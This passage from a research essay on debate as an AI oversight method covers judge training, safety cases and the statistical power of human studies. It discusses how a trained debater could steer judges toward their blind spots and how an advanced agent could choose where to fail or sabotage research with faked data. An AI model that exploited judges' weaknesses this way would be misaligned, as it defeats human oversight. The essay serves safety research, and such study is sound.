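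This is reassuring only if practice helps against every possible system, and an experiment with one debater tests only one system. S_P is the most likely exception, because it has the strongest incentive to exploit any bad habits that practice has created. Researchers who test naive judges against a current model also don't know how high this minimum is, because they haven't measured A(naive, S_N).

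The shortcut also fails for comparisons between protocols. Suppose naive judges score 60% with consultancy and 66% with debate, and practice raises both scores to 82%, perhaps because judges learn how to question a consultant. Debate's 6-point advantage would disappear even though practice lowered nobody's accuracy.

### No strategy reliably fools the judge

Some safety arguments depend on how well judges do against the worst arguments they could face. In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular way. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection and sends back a research paper after, for example, 12 hours. Buhl and colleagues want to rule out sabotage, such as faked data.

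A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. At that point, the agent is wrong on no more than a small fraction of questions.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The limit on the agent's error rate depends on human judgment. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out over training, so they need limits on the systematic errors of both the human judges and the AI model that imitates their verdicts during training.

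They suggest using trial debates as evidence about the people, and they list three ways it could fall short. It is unclear what error rate would be low enough, results from checkable subjects such as mathematics may not carry over to others, and people may have biases that researchers don't know about. They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they say the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

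An invented example shows why this limit matters. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, needs at least 20 bad ones to sabotage a paper and, for simplicity, goes wrong exactly as often as its judges do. If the judges are wrong 1% of the time, we should expect about ten bad actions, too few for sabotage. If trained debaters steer the judges toward questions they get wrong 5% of the time, we should expect about 50. A trial on ordinary questions could measure the 1% error rate without revealing the 5% rate on questions the debaters choose.

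The bad actions may also do more damage than random mistakes would. UK AISI notes in its research agenda that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, but that a sufficiently advanced model could choose where to fail. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every remaining error leads to the worst outcome.

#### Why an average is not enough

A judge's average accuracy depends on how often each strategy comes up in the experiment. Suppose one debate in 200 uses a strategy that always fools the judge. That strategy lowers measured accuracy by half a percentage point at most, and there is a 46% chance that it never appears in an experiment with 154 debates. But a system trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to use it in every debate.

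A perfect record over a few dozen debates can't establish that a judge's error rate is very low. The two best judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were right in all 36 of their human debates. Even if we ignore that they were identified as the best only after the results were known, 36 correct judgments in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 8% at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, a judge would need about 300 debates without a mistake, and the limit would apply only to similar debates.

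*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that optimization also concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Reviewers can then miss a larger share of the mistakes even if their average skill hasn't changed.

#### What a real guarantee would require

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows what researchers would need to know about people to get a guarantee that holds against every strategy an AI system could use. In the set-up, a person reviews an AI system's claim through a series of small checks and accepts it only if enough of them pass. In one example, an organizer looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements.

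Suppose a bad schedule breaks at least a tenth of several hundred requirements, and the organizer notices a broken one 80% of the time. Each random check then has at most a 92% chance of letting the bad schedule through. The chance that it survives 36 checks is at most about 5%, whatever the AI writes to defend it. The checks can also reject a good schedule. If the organizer wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a schedule that meets every requirement passes all 36 only about 70% of the time.

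The calculation works only if the 80% holds for every kind of conflict. Suppose a fifth of the requirements involve time zones, and the organizer misses every conflict with those requirements but catches all others. The average is still 80%, but a system that confines its conflicts to those requirements will get its schedule accepted, however many checks the organizer makes.

Zhang and colleagues assume such limits on human error and ran their simulations only with AI models, so the limits for real people are still unknown. Experimenters might be able to measure them for very simple checks, where the AI has little chance to influence the person. For a free-form debate, experimenters would have to consider everything a debater could write.

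Experiments with people are better at refuting the claim that an oversight method works than at confirming it. One strategy that repeatedly fools different judges is enough to refute it, provided the judges suit the purpose. A strategy that fools beginners shows a danger to users, while developers who plan to employ trained overseers should look for one that fools practiced judges.

### A study that would help

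No experiment has yet separated the effects of practice, protocol and opponent. AISI lists the design of such human studies among the problems it wants researchers to work on. One possible design has five steps:

1. Recruit one pool of people and randomly choose half to practice. They judge, say, ten debates and ten consultancies and see the correct answer after each. The others get only instructions and one practice round.
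2. Test everyone on a subject that nobody practiced, without revealing the answers. Assign debate or consultancy at random, and use the same questions and debaters for both groups.
3. Let one copy of the debating system train against the naive judges' verdicts and another against the practiced judges' verdicts, with equal amounts of data and computing power.
4. Recruit new judges for both groups in the same way.
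5. Test both groups against both trained systems.

Random assignment would prevent researchers from mistaking the effects of selection for the effects of practice, but only if they keep track of people who quit. If the weakest judges give up halfway through training, the rest will look better even if practice taught them nothing. The researchers should invite everyone to the test, including those who quit, and count each person in the group they started in.

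After the third step, the most useful comparison is how well practiced and naive judges each do against the system that trained against their own group. If practiced judges easily beat the system that trained against naive judges but not the one that trained against practiced judges, practice has replaced one set of weaknesses with another.

Training a debater may take far more verdicts than people can give. Researchers could train an AI model to predict each group's verdicts, train the debater against that model, and then test the debater on people. If the debater still failed to fool anyone, that would be encouraging but not proof, because longer training might have found a way.

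#### How many judgments?

Such a study could answer some questions cheaply and others only at great expense. Suppose the true accuracies in the test on the unseen subject are:

| | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive judges | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Practiced judges | 74% | 84% | 10 points |

The gains differ by four points. With n independent judgments in each of the four cells, the standard error of that difference is

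√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.66 × 0.34 + 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.84 × 0.16) / n]

With 150 judgments per cell, the standard error is about 7.3 percentage points, nearly twice the four-point difference. If researchers observed a difference of exactly four points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −10 to 18 points. If the true difference were four points, they would find a statistically significant result only about 9% of the time.

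Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that they would detect a real difference four times in five. For that, the difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, and the study would need about 3,900 judgments per cell, or roughly 15,600 in total. Other questions need far fewer:

| Question | True difference | Judgments per cell for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Does practice raise accuracy in debate? | 18 points | About 90 |
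| Does debate beat consultancy, averaged over both groups? | 8 points | About 240 |
| Does practice change debate's advantage? | 4 points | About 3,900 |

Readers could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of practice from a small study. With 150 judgments per cell, a gain of ten points for practiced judges would be statistically significant (p = 0.03), while a gain of six points for naive judges would not (p = 0.28). The difference between the two gains could well be due to chance, so these results would hardly show that debate helps only people who have practiced.

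Two recent experiments show how easily this problem arises. Liu and colleagues tested rhetorical tricks whose effects differed by up to four points, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.96). Carro and colleagues planned their study to detect whether the protocol's effect depended on people's earlier beliefs. They calculated that 20 participants per cell would be enough, assuming an effect that is "medium" by a common statistical convention. In a study with two protocols, two groups and accuracies like those above, a medium effect would be a difference in gains of about 44 points.

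Even 3,900 verdicts per cell may be too few, because verdicts by the same person are not independent. If each judge gave ten verdicts in a single cell, with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the study would need about 5,700 per cell. Researchers could reduce this number somewhat by having each judge use both protocols, so that a judge's overall skill cancels out of the comparison.

A study with 600 independent judgments per cell would be more realistic. It would estimate the gain from debate as ten points for practiced judges, give or take about five, and six points for naive judges, give or take about five and a half. The researchers still couldn't tell whether practice changes the gain by four points, but they could tell whether debate helps each group, which matters more to a developer choosing a protocol.
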